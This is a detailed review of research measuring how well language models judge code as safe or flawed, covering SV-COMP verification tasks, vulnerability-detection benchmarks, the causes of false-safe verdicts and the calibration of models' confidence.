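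Length had a similar effect in the full set. The non-terminating programs for which GPT-5 gave a valid witness averaged 4,874 tokens (fragments of words or code). Those it correctly called non-terminating but gave an invalid witness for averaged 10,356, and those it wrongly called terminating averaged 13,492. All five models also scored lower on the longest third of the programs than on the shortest third. Sultan and colleagues note that length is a proxy for other properties, such as the number of variables and the depth of the branching.

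GPT-5 had the most trouble with programs derived from multi-threaded code. It failed on 15% of one such group, mostly through false alarms, and on almost none of the programs built around simple loops, arrays or recursion.

### Public programs with public answers

The SV-COMP programs and their expected verdicts are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Bayer and colleagues did not test for this. They consider it unlikely that the training data contained the verdicts alongside the programs, but the same repository provides both.

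Recognising tasks instead of analysing them is a known problem in SV-COMP. In an earlier year, the competition disqualified the verifier Deagle from several categories because it used names in the programs to work out which group a task belonged to and adjusted its settings to match. Deagle's developers wrote that shortcut into the tool, but a language model could pick up a similar one from its training data without anyone intending it.

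Sultan and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that memorization explains their results. The models did worse on longer programs, and reasoning models did much better than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. The models often failed to give a valid witness, and they could state the conditions for non-termination in a format that the researchers say is not available online. Sultan and colleagues also report that renaming functions and variables did not lower performance, although according to the paper's appendix this test used a different benchmark.

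The ability to state exact conditions is the best of these arguments, because a memorised verdict would not supply the condition, but it covers only short programs. The invalid witnesses are more ambiguous, because a model that remembered the one-word answer to a task but could not work out the reason would also give right verdicts with bad witnesses. A decline with length is also inconclusive, since a long file may be harder both to memorise and to analyse.

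The weaker models tested by Bayer and colleagues missed half of the violations, so they cannot have memorised many verdicts. A more direct way to check the stronger models for memorisation would be to make small edits to the programs that reverse the correct answer. For example, if the loop from SV-COMP subtracted 1 instead of 2, it would stop for every input, and a model that had memorised the original verdict would probably raise a false alarm. None of the three teams tried such edits.

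## Judging real code for security flaws

Every SV-COMP task comes with a property to check and a recorded answer. Ordinary software has neither, so researchers who test models on it mostly use vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) that someone has already found and fixed. The code before the fix is certainly faulty, but the code after it may still contain other flaws, so a warning about the fixed code can be right even though a benchmark counts it as a false alarm. A warning about the faulty code can also be wrong if it describes a flaw that isn't there and misses the real one.

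### One kernel flaw, a hundred times

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (May 2025), the security researcher Sean Heelan measured how reliably a model finds one flaw that he had discovered by hand in the Linux kernel's code for sharing files over a network. When a logged-in client authenticates again, the kernel frees the memory that holds the user's record. If the new attempt fails in a certain way, other code keeps using the freed memory. Attackers can sometimes exploit this kind of flaw, called a use-after-free, to take over a machine.

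Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 about 3,300 lines of code, enough to understand the flaw, and asked it to look for use-after-free errors. He ran the request 100 times, without giving the model any tools. o3 found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no bug in 66, and reported something false in 28 (the published counts add up to 102). Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 runs out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. When Heelan supplied about 12,000 lines, o3 found the flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, but in those longer runs it also reported a similar flaw in the code for logging off. Heelan had not known about that flaw, and it turned out to be real.

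If the runs are independent and each has an 8% chance of finding the flaw, a user needs 36 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 1% per run, the user needs 299. Someone also has to sort the true reports from the false ones, and Heelan put the ratio of true to false reports at about 1 to 50 for the larger input.

The 66 false-safe verdicts are partly due to his instructions to report nothing rather than risk a false positive. He also did not run the test on repaired code. If o3 had answered "no bug" in 66% of those runs too, that answer would not have helped show whether the flaw was there.

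### Repeated runs on 2026 models

The closest match with newer models is *Needles and haystacks* (2026) by Semgrep, a company that sells a code analyser. In April 2026, its researchers ran five models eight times each on two known flaws in the operating systems OpenBSD and FreeBSD. The models saw either the whole source file or only the function with the flaw. The table counts the runs, out of eight, in which a model gave the flaw as its main finding and explained at least part of how it works.

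| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did much better when given less code, but Semgrep's researchers knew which function to show them. Someone scanning a new project would have to ask about every function. The test included only flawed functions, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms that would produce. Semgrep also benefits from this result, because its analyser can pick out suspicious places for a model to examine.

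The prompt was "find the vulnerability in this file", which implies that there is one, so the models rarely called the code safe, unlike o3 in Heelan's test. When they missed the flaw, they usually reported a different one. DeepSeek R1, however, described every element of the OpenBSD flaw and then concluded that the code was safe.

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as agents that could search a project and choose which code to read closely. The models examined four WordPress plugins of 12,000 to 352,000 lines, each with a known vulnerability. With five prompts, each run three times per plugin, each model had 60 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 found the known flaw in 63% of its attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 48% and GPT-5.4 in 47%.

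These averages hide large differences between flaws. The three models just named found the flaw in one plugin with every prompt, but all six models missed the flaw in another plugin in a total of 90 attempts. Repeating a scan helps only with flaws that a model sometimes finds. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, giving the same result in all three repetitions for 95% of plugin and prompt combinations, but it also had the most flaws that it never found.

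### Models that flag most of what they see

Tests that include sound code show the other kind of error. In May 2026, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, published what they call a white-box benchmark, meaning that the models could see the source code. It contains functions in C, Java and Python, and a model has to say whether each is vulnerable and name the type of weakness. The published rates imply 78 vulnerable functions and 72 sound ones, which gives these miss counts:

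| Model | Vulnerable functions missed | Sound functions flagged | Share of all functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 (8%) | 31 (43%) | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 (9%) | 26 (36%) | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 (10%) | 20 (28%) | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8 (10%) | 33 (46%) | 69% |
| Codex 5.3 | 14 (18%) | 11 (15%) | 50% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 20 (26%) | 24 (33%) | 55% |
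| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 12 (15%) | 7 (10%) | 49% |

A model gets credit only if it names exactly the right category from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of weakness types. If it calls a function vulnerable but picks a neighbouring category, such as hard-coded passwords instead of weak encryption, the answer counts as a miss. The rate of false-safe verdicts is therefore at most the miss rate in the table, and the share of functions flagged may be higher than shown.

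The last model in the table belongs to the researchers' own company. They argue that security needs specialised models, and present theirs as the best because it has the highest precision and the fewest false alarms. They also trained it to answer "benign" when unsure, and it missed twice as many vulnerable functions as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Which model is better depends on whether missing a flaw is worse than wasting an hour on a false alarm. The difference in miss rates is also uncertain because the test included only 78 vulnerable functions. The 95% intervals are 9% to 25% for the company's model and 4% to 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

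### The same function before and after its repair

A low miss rate means little if a model flags nearly everything. A paired test checks for this by showing the model a vulnerable function and, separately, the fixed version. A model that recognises the flaw should flag only the vulnerable one.

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested 68 models without tools this way on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. They asked each model about each function three times and used the majority verdict. The table shows results for five of the models as percentages of pairs. The miss rate in the last column is the sum of the two columns before it.

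| Model | Only vulnerable version flagged | Both flagged | Both called safe | Only patched version flagged | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 3.7 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 3.4 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.2 | 67.4 | 18.8 | 5.6 | 24.4 |

Claude Opus 4.8 called both the vulnerable and repaired versions safe in 27.1% of the pairs and flagged both in 53.3%, so the repair didn't change its verdict in about four out of five pairs. GPT-5.2 missed only 7% of the vulnerable functions, but it also flagged 84% of the repaired ones. Its F1 score of 0.67 was the highest among the seven models that the researchers accessed through commercial services, but a script that labeled every function vulnerable would get the same score.

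A better measure is how much more often a model flags vulnerable functions than repaired ones. A model that flagged every function with the same probability p would flag only the vulnerable function in a share p(1 − p) of the pairs, and only the repaired one in an equal share. Subtracting the second share from the first removes this effect of chance. The difference is 22 percentage points for Grok 4.3, 16 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 9 for GPT-5.2. For 37 of the 68 models, it is not clearly different from zero.

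Claude Opus 4.8 called 29% of the vulnerable functions safe and 45% of the repaired ones, so its safe verdict lowered the odds that a function was vulnerable by only about a third. On the short SV-COMP programs, a safe verdict from Claude Opus 4.7 cut the risk by a factor of ten. The pairs are unusually hard to tell apart, though, because the two versions of each function are nearly identical. A model may be better at telling a vulnerable function from an unrelated harmless one, and some of the repaired functions may have other flaws.

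Some pairs may also be impossible to judge, because a function can be dangerous only when other code calls it in a certain way. Nobody has measured how well people do on these pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk offer indirect evidence that the text contains useful information. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of open models, the numbers a model computes as it reads. In pairs of similar length, the classifier typically ranked the vulnerable version as more suspicious 78% of the time, while the verdicts of the six models they examined most closely were little or no better than chance. But the classifier may have learned to notice the kind of code that repairs usually add, since it did little better than chance when a repair removed code.

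### How the prompt moves the errors

In *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*, Walker (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to list the flaws in 435 vulnerable C functions and in their repaired versions. He tested the same functions with four prompts that differed in the evidence they demanded. Walker works for ZeroPath, which sells a system for finding vulnerabilities. The percentages are medians of three runs.

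| Evidence required for each flaw | Vulnerable functions flagged | Repaired functions flagged | Known flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 52.4 | 27.1 |
| Limited | 52.2 | 36.6 | 25.1 |
| Extensive | 54.6 | 37.7 | 27.6 |
| Extensive, checked by a second agent | 57.2 | 43.2 | 28.5 |

Asking for limited evidence made the model flag 16 percentage points fewer of the repaired functions and 11 points fewer of the vulnerable ones. The miss rate based only on yes-or-no verdicts rose from 37% to 48%. But the share of functions in which the model found the known flaw fell by only 2 points, because most of the lost warnings about vulnerable functions had concerned something other than that flaw.

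The last column also puts the yes-or-no results in perspective. With no evidence required, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 63% of the vulnerable functions but identified the known flaw in only 27%. A miss rate based on verdicts alone, like the one in the paired test, can therefore be much too low as a measure of how often a model overlooks a particular flaw. (Another run of Claude Opus 4.6 decided which findings matched the known flaw, with the fix in front of it. A human expert agreed with 98% of the 52 decisions checked by hand.)

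Asking a model for reasons can also increase alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports this for GPT-4o, which had to decide whether short programs met their written requirements. On one set of exercises, asking it to explain its verdict reduced the number of faulty programs it accepted from 19 to 0, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451. This may differ from Walker's result because Walker demanded evidence for each alarm, which makes raising one harder, while asking for an explanation of the overall verdict may encourage the model to look for defects. This is only a guess, because the tasks and models also differ.

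A more specific prompt can help without such a trade-off. Neef and colleagues found that agents generally did better when the prompt named the type of vulnerability to look for. A user who does not know the type could run a separate scan for each common type, but would then have more reports to check.

### Models reviewing code they wrote themselves

Models often write code with flaws that they can recognise afterwards. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) collected 3,500 programs that seven models wrote in response to ordinary programming requests. Their company's solver-based analyser found at least one vulnerability in 55.8% of the programs.

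A typical example is a line of C that allocates n × 4 bytes to hold n integers. If the machine calculates sizes in 32 bits and n is 2³⁰ + 1, the product wraps around to 4, so the program gets room for one integer and then writes more than a billion. The solver supplies such a value of n as a counterexample.

For the review test, Blain and Noiseux used an earlier, smaller collection of programs written by five models that all date from before mid-2025. They asked each model to review those of its own programs for which the solver had produced a counterexample, looking for security vulnerabilities. The models recognised 70 of the 89 programs as vulnerable and missed 19 (21.3%). Mistral Large caught all 17 of its own, while GPT-4o caught 12 of 18 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13 of 19.

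Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models have learned about these flaws but fail to apply that knowledge when writing code. That is plausible, but the test included no secure programs, so Mistral Large might have flagged any program it reviewed. The models also didn't review one another's code, so the test can't show whether a model is more lenient towards its own.

Some of the 19 misses may also be defensible. The solver's check assumes 32-bit arithmetic and lets n take any value. On a 64-bit machine, the product in the example would not wrap for any positive 32-bit n, and in a real program the calling code might keep n small.

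### Agents and conventional analysers on whole projects

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, compared agents with conventional analysers on 265 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. The study first appeared in January 2026, and its current version uses newer models. The agents, Codex and Claude Code, could search the project, read files and run commands, but had no internet access. The conventional analysers follow fixed rules and use no language model. Adding up the published results by type of flaw gives these totals:

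| System | Type | Known flaws found (recall) | Warnings that matched a known flaw (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Agent with tools | 192 of 265 (72%) | 31% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | Agent with tools | 165 of 265 (62%) | 46% |
| CodeQL | Conventional | 37 of 265 (14%) | 3% |
| SpotBugs | Conventional, Java only | 23 of 155 (15%) | 2% |
| Semgrep | Conventional | 7 of 215 (3%) | 0.3% |
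| Clang Static Analyzer | Conventional, C and C++ only | 0 of 110 | 0% |

The agents found far more flaws than the analysers, with fewer false warnings per flaw found, but they still missed 28% and 38% of the flaws. The precision figures are pessimistic, because a warning about a real but unknown flaw counts as false. The researchers ran each agent only once. The flaws were also public, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of some of them.

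Results depended heavily on how a system used its model. RepoAudit, a specialised detector that follows a fixed sequence of steps, found 2 of the 110 C and C++ flaws with GPT-5.4, while Codex found 66 with the same model. Knowledge of the project also helped. Fifty of the flaws were memory leaks, which a reader can spot only by knowing which functions reserve memory and which release it. When the researchers supplied a list of these functions, Codex's count of leaks rose from 34 to 45, Claude Code's from 40 to 48, and CodeQL's from 3 to 28.

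Li and colleagues also ran the systems on current versions of 24 projects and parts of projects, for which no list of flaws exists. Codex gave 44 warnings, of which 9 were judged false. Claude Code gave 131, of which 103 were judged false. That leaves 35 apparently real flaws from Codex and 28 from Claude Code, although Claude Code had found more of the known ones. Codex judged all of these warnings, including its own, which could have tilted the comparison in its favour. The researchers checked 621 of its judgements on all the systems' warnings by hand and agreed with 94% of them.

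### Why many findings do not mean few flaws remain

By 2026, models had found serious flaws that people had overlooked for years. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude Code to find several remotely exploitable vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes one of them. Such discoveries do not show how many similar flaws the model missed.

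Estimating how many flaws a search missed requires its recall, the share of all flaws that it finds, as well as the number of findings. If a search finds F flaws and its recall is r, then F(1 − r)/r remain. A hundred findings leave about 11 flaws if the recall is 90%, 100 if it is 50%, and 900 if it is 10%, but in a live project nobody knows r. Anthropic, for example, ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 caused crashes in between 150 and 175 cases. Some of the remaining entry points may be sound, and others may have crashes that the models did not trigger, but there is no way to tell from the count how many are of each kind.

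Researchers can estimate recall by testing a system on an old version of a program and counting how many of the flaws disclosed since then it finds. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) at IBM did this in *The History Is the Detector* with wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections. Their system, using the small model GPT-5 mini, found 33 of 64 flaws, while the best competing system found 22. Together, all the systems found 43 and missed 21. The true number of misses is probably higher, because the 64 include only disclosed flaws.

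Repeating a scan until nothing new turns up does not replace such a test. Wu and colleagues scanned an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with identical settings. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 suspicious places. Together, the scans reported 243 different places, but only 56 appeared in all ten. From the number of places that appeared only once or twice, the researchers estimated that repeating the scan indefinitely would turn up about 302 in total.

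That estimate covers only what the system can report. The system uses rules derived from past vulnerabilities to select places in the code, and the model judges only those places. Of 21 flaws in Pillow that were disclosed later, 16 never reached the model because no rule matched them or an early filter removed them. A typical scan reported one of the other five, and ten scans together reported four, so more scans could have added at most one.

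Other studies report more consistent results from repeated scans, but their consistency figures count only flaws that a model found at least once. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from another company that sells a code analyser, reports that 85% of the reference vulnerabilities found by models appeared in all five scans, compared with 14% of the models' additional reports. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), an average run recovered about 68% to 91% of the confirmed flaws that the same model found over two runs. A model that always found the same three flaws out of a hundred would therefore score as perfectly consistent on either measure.

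## Why models call faulty code safe, and how confident they are

Most models write out some reasoning before their verdict, which can show where they went wrong. Bayer and colleagues used this reasoning to sort the mistakes from one run of their test of 14 models on C programs. In that run, the models wrongly called code safe 1,069 times and raised 148 false alarms, a ratio of 7.2 to 1.

That ratio depends on the test's balanced mix of programs. With the mix of the full SV-COMP 2025 collection, the same error rates would make the ratio 1.8 to 1. The error rates show the lean towards "safe" more clearly. The models together missed about 31% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 4% of the correct programs.

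### Where the reasoning failed

Claude Opus 4.7 sorted each false-safe verdict into one of five categories. The table shows the percentage of verdicts in each category, overall and for each property.

| What went wrong | All | Memory safety | No overflow | Termination | Unreachability | No data race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the edge case that triggers the fault | 44 | 68 | 40 | 7 | 37 | 52 |
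| Identified the fault but dismissed it | 27 | 28 | 32 | 18 | 21 | 35 |
| Reasoned incorrectly | 19 | 3 | 27 | 26 | 33 | 13 |
| Confused "can" with "must" | 8 | <1 | 2 | 49 | 5 | 0 |
| Analysed the code superficially | 1 | <1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Number of false-safe verdicts | 1,069 | 273 | 214 | 136 | 241 | 205 |

One of the memory-safety programs shows how easily a reader can miss an edge case. It fills an array A with 1,024 arbitrary integers, which C numbers from 0 to 1,023, and then looks for the first zero:

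```
for (i = 0; A[i] != 0; i++) {
    if (i >= 1024) break;
}
```

The loop reads A[i] before it checks that i is within the array, so if none of the 1,024 numbers is zero, the program reads A[1024], which lies outside the array. The error does not occur if the array contains a zero. Qwen3-8B called the program safe because the array has a fixed place in memory, and its reasoning did not address which values i could take.

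In the second category, the model identifies the fault but then dismisses it. One program sets 41 bytes to zero from the start of a 40-byte record. Devstral 2 worked out both sizes correctly, but argued that the extra byte would still fall within the stack, the memory that holds a function's local variables, so the program would not crash. It concluded, "This is acceptable." Its prediction may well be right for a typical machine, but the question was whether every memory access was valid, and writing to the 41st byte is invalid.

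Unlike the rest, these 292 verdicts come with an answer that describes the fault. Someone who reads the explanation can still catch it, but a script that keeps only the final verdict will miss it. DeepSeek R1 made the same kind of mistake in Semgrep's test, describing the OpenBSD flaw and then calling the code safe.

Mistral Large 3's answer about the loop that keeps subtracting 2 from an unsigned integer is harder to classify. The model correctly wrote that an odd x would reach 1 and then wrap around, but it then made two mistakes. First, it wrote that 1 − 2 wraps to one less than the largest integer. The loop would stop from that number, which is even, but 1 − 2 actually wraps to the largest integer. Second, after correctly calling the largest integer odd, the model claimed that repeatedly subtracting 2 from an odd number eventually gives 0. Subtracting 2 from an odd number always gives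 another odd number, so the facts already in the answer were enough to reach the right conclusion.

Almost half of the false-safe verdicts on termination came from confusing "can" with "must". In one program, a loop runs as long as a function returns 0, and the function may return 0 or 1 each time. Mistral Large 3 answered that the loop will terminate because the function "can return 1" at any point. But the termination property requires every possible run to end, and in one possible run the function returns 0 for ever. If a fair coin decided each value, that run would have probability 0, but the property would still cover it.

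Misreading this property also leads models to raise false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7 attributed 23 of the 31 false alarms on termination to a misunderstanding of what the property requires. Across all properties, about half of the false alarms came from incorrect reasoning, a quarter from excessive caution, and only 5% from bugs the model had made up.

### A classification made by a model

Bayer and colleagues reviewed only some of the answers by hand, and they don't report how often they agreed with Claude Opus 4.7's classifications. Claude Opus 4.7 was also one of the 14 models tested. This probably had little direct effect on the percentages, since its miss rate implies that it gave only about 20 of the 1,069 verdicts. Mistakes in sorting the other models' answers could matter more. The categories overlap. For example, the answer about the unsigned loop could count as either incorrect reasoning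 or a fault that the model identified and dismissed.

A blind comparison with human judges would have helped. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) describes one for a different task, deciding whether a reported finding matched a known vulnerability. Two doctoral students in security labelled 50 findings without seeing the model's decisions, and the model agreed with them on 48. Choosing the reason for a mistake takes more judgement than matching two descriptions of a flaw, so agreement might well be lower.

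The percentages also reflect weak models more than strong ones. Judging by the published miss rates, the six models that missed the most violations produced about three quarters of the false-safe verdicts. The study doesn't break the percentages down by model, so it doesn't show whether the strongest models fail in the same proportions.

Bayer and colleagues inspected mistakes by hand in an earlier trial on 179 simpler C programs. They found errors in basic arithmetic, off-by-one array positions, and gaps in the models' knowledge of library functions and memory layout. This supports the idea that many of the mistakes are genuine errors of reasoning, although they give no counts.

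### What fine-tuned detectors miss

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, give a different list of causes. They fine-tuned (trained further on a specialised task) five open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters to detect vulnerabilities in C and C++ functions from real projects. GPT-5.4 was given the correct label for each function and wrote a reference explanation. Qwen3.5-plus compared the fine-tuned models' explanations with the reference explanations, drew up eight categories of error from a sample of 3,000, and assigned every mistake to one category.

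Two categories of error generally dominated the misses: misapplying the definition of a vulnerability type, and "concurrency and lifecycle", which covers locks, data races and when a program may safely free memory. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B in one setting, these made up 37.0% and 24.6% of the misses, compared with 21.7% and 10.0% of the false alarms. False alarms more often came from misreading the order in which code runs or from wrong beliefs about library functions.

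The two studies categorize mistakes differently, so they do not necessarily disagree. Huang and colleagues have no category for missed edge cases. If a model overlooked a use-after-free on a rarely taken path, Bayer and colleagues could classify it as a missed edge case, and Huang and colleagues as a lifecycle error. The studies also use different code, and real projects such as the Linux kernel rely far more on conventions about which part of the code owns a piece of memory.

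The labels are a more serious problem for the fine-tuning study. It combines three public datasets, and its evidence for their quality is that more than half of the labels in each are correct. If a function labelled vulnerable is actually safe, a correct verdict of "safe" counts as a miss, and Qwen3.5-plus still has to name an error in the reasoning. Huang and colleagues caution that their percentages describe what the evaluator wrote about the failures, not how the detectors work internally.

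### When "safe" is the default

Some models may call faulty code safe because that is their default answer, whatever the code contains. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 68 models on pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, and most models flagged nearly every pair or cleared nearly every pair. The researchers also compared eight models with versions altered to stop them from refusing requests. In seven of the eight cases, the altered version was more or less willing to say "safe", but its ability to tell the vulnerable function from the repaired one differed by no more than 3.5 percentage points.

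Huang and colleagues' results suggest that asking for reasons can have a similar effect. They trained two versions of each detector, one to give only a verdict and one to give its reasons first, and tested both on vulnerable functions and on the same functions after repair.

| Model | Missed, verdict only | Missed, with explanation | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
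| Qwen3-8B | 28% | 51% | 62% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28% | 46% | 61% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 40% | 68% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 27% | 54% | 68% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 43% | 47% | 46% | 50% |

When models had to explain their answers, four of the five raised fewer false alarms, but all five missed more vulnerabilities. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model that can't build a complete argument for a flaw calls the code safe by default. The figures fit this for every model except the fifth, which did not raise fewer false alarms. Explanations also did not make the models better at telling vulnerable functions from repaired ones. The models flagged vulnerable functions 5 to 11 percentage points more often than repaired ones without explanations, and only 3 to 7 points more often with them.

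This may be a weakness of small models trained on explanations that another model wrote. On the SV-COMP programs, the larger Qwen3-32B caught many more violations with its thinking mode on and raised hardly any more false alarms.

### Tone, probability and agreement

A wrong verdict that code is safe does more damage if the reader has no reason to doubt it. A verdict can seem confident because of its tone, because the model states a high probability, or because the model gives the same answer every time. It can show one of these signs without the others, and only the stated probability and the consistency of the answers are easy to measure.

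How confident a model sounds depends heavily on what the prompt allows. If the model can only choose between "OKAY" and "ERROR", its final answer can't show how uncertain it is.

A stated probability is useful if it is *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the verdicts a model gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration depends on the mix of programs as well as on the model. If Claude Opus 4.7 had stated 92% confidence in each of its safe verdicts, that figure would have been well calibrated on the balanced SV-COMP test, but too low for the full collection's mix, where about 98% of them would be right.

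A badly calibrated score can still be useful for ranking. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026), which describes a system for finding memory faults, distinguishes ranking from classification. If faulty functions tend to score higher than sound ones, a reviewer can check the highest-scoring functions first, even though no score proves that a function is faulty. The system uses its models' scores only to order the work, and confirms each finding by analysing the surrounding code and reproducing the fault.

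No published study appears to directly measure how confident models are when they wrongly call a given piece of code safe. Bayer and colleagues did not ask for probabilities. The closest evidence is about code the models had just written themselves.

### High confidence in insecure code

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, June 2026) examined 36,000 Python programs that three models wrote for 100 security-related tasks. After each program, the researchers asked the model, in a separate request, for the probability that the code was secure. They then ran functional tests, which check that a program does its job, and tests that try to exploit it.

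They summarise the results as the *expected calibration error*. This sorts the programs into ten groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between the average confidence and the share that were actually secure in each group, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − c_b|,

where n_b is the number of programs in group b, N the total, s_b the share that were secure and c_b the average confidence. A model that always states 100% and is right 20% of the time has an error of 0.8. The third and fourth columns below give this error, first for all programs and then only for those that passed the functional tests.

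| Model | Secure programs | Calibration error | Error if functional tests passed | Insecure, with confidence of 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 14% | 0.46 | 0.29 | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 6% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 38.3% |

The errors for all programs are almost entirely due to overconfidence. The last column, which the study calls False Trust, gives the share of all programs that were insecure and had high confidence. The paper's discussion treats GPT-4o-mini's figure, 33.9%, as the share of its high-confidence programs that were insecure. But only 14% of the model's programs were secure, so even if all of those had high confidence, at least 71% of its high-confidence programs were insecure. The same calculation gives at least 51% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and at least 86% for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

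These figures make the models look worse at judging security than they were. The models were told to assume that each program passed its functional tests, but the scoring counted every program that failed them as insecure. About 64% of GPT-4o-mini's programs and 86% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's failed the tests. The errors for programs that passed, 0.15 to 0.29, are a fairer measure and still large. Another table in the paper gives much lower rates of False Trust for the same tasks, between 9% and 17%, and the reason for the difference is unclear. At those rates, at least 36% to 59% of the high-confidence programs were insecure.

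Confidence was even less reliable when the models had to repair known vulnerabilities in real projects. On 125 such tasks, between 70% and 83% of the patches were both insecure and given a confidence of at least 80%. Only about 16% of GPT-4o-mini's patches were secure, so it gave high confidence to nearly every insecure one. Many patches failed because the project no longer compiled, which the models could not check. Among the patches that did compile, the calibration error was still about 0.5.

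The calibration error also depended on how confidence was measured. Siddiq and colleagues also calculated confidence for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini from the probabilities that the models assigned to each fragment of code as they wrote it. This gave an error of about 0.8, because a model can assign high probabilities to the code it writes even when the program is insecure. When GPT-4o-mini had to list possible vulnerabilities before stating a probability, its error ranged from less than 0.1 to 0.55, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in its answers.

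It is uncertain how far these findings apply to cases where a model wrongly calls other people's code safe. A model may judge code it has just written differently from code written by others, and GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are far behind the current frontier. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) found more overconfidence on coding tasks in weaker models and in rarer programming languages, so stronger models may do better, and the models most likely to miss a fault may be the least likely to express doubt.

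People can also trust insecure code when no model has called it safe. Ren (2026), in *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation*, uses "false security confidence" for the trust that arises when generated code passes its functional tests but is insecure. For example, a login page can accept every correct password and reject every wrong one in the tests, yet still let in an attacker who types a database command. This differs from a false-safe verdict, in which the model itself wrongly calls the code safe.

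### The same wrong answer every time

Repeating a question shows how stable a model's answer is, but a stable answer can still be wrong. Qwen3-8B called the earlier array program safe in all eight runs, four of them with thinking mode on. In Heelan's test, o3 reported no bug in most runs, so a majority vote would have given the wrong answer.

Across four runs, the overall accuracy of the models tested by Bayer and colleagues had a standard deviation of less than 1.5 percentage points. This consistency is little evidence of the models' confidence, because the researchers had set the randomness of the answers to zero for every model except Claude Opus 4.7, so similar results were to be expected.

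Siddiq and colleagues report a calibration error close to zero for a measure they call sampling-based consistency. This measure is the share of a model's 20 programs for a task that passed the functional and security tests. That share is the true success rate, so the low error does not show that agreement is a reliable guide. A user without those tests could not calculate the measure.

Disagreement between runs is more informative because it can reveal uncertainty that doesn't show in a model's stated confidence, as it did for Qwen3-32B on the termination tasks.

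Outside code, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a similar gap between how certain models say they are and what they do. Models could answer difficult questions or abstain, and the penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 0.1 to 100. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, answering is worthwhile above 9% confidence when the penalty is 0.1, but only above 99% when it is 100. The models hardly changed how often they abstained. Their stated confidence was often informative, however, and replacing answers below a confidence threshold with abstentions afterwards would have avoided much of the loss. A user who asks for a probability along with a safety verdict can likewise treat low-confidence answers as "unknown", but this will not catch a fault when the model is sure the code is safe.

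## What specifications and structured arguments add

Most of the false-safe verdicts in Bayer and colleagues' test came from an edge case the model overlooked or a fault it noticed and dismissed. Several teams have tried to prevent such mistakes by making the model's reasoning more precise. They prescribe the steps of the argument, break the program into parts with written contracts, train the model on exact analyses, or ask for a counterexample instead of a review. In each case the model still gives the verdict, and no solver confirms it.

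### A template for the argument

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, tested a method from Meta that they call *semi-formal reasoning*. The prompt contains a template, and the model has to fill in every part before it answers. To compare two patches (proposed changes to a program), it must write down:

- what each patch changes and what the tests check;
- for each test, whether it passes with each patch, and the path through the code that leads to that result;
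- a counterexample, if the patches differ;
- a conclusion that follows from the definition of equivalence.

Two patches count as equivalent if every test in the project gives the same result for both. The model, working as an agent, could search and read the project's files and run small Python scripts of its own, but it could not run the project's code or tests.

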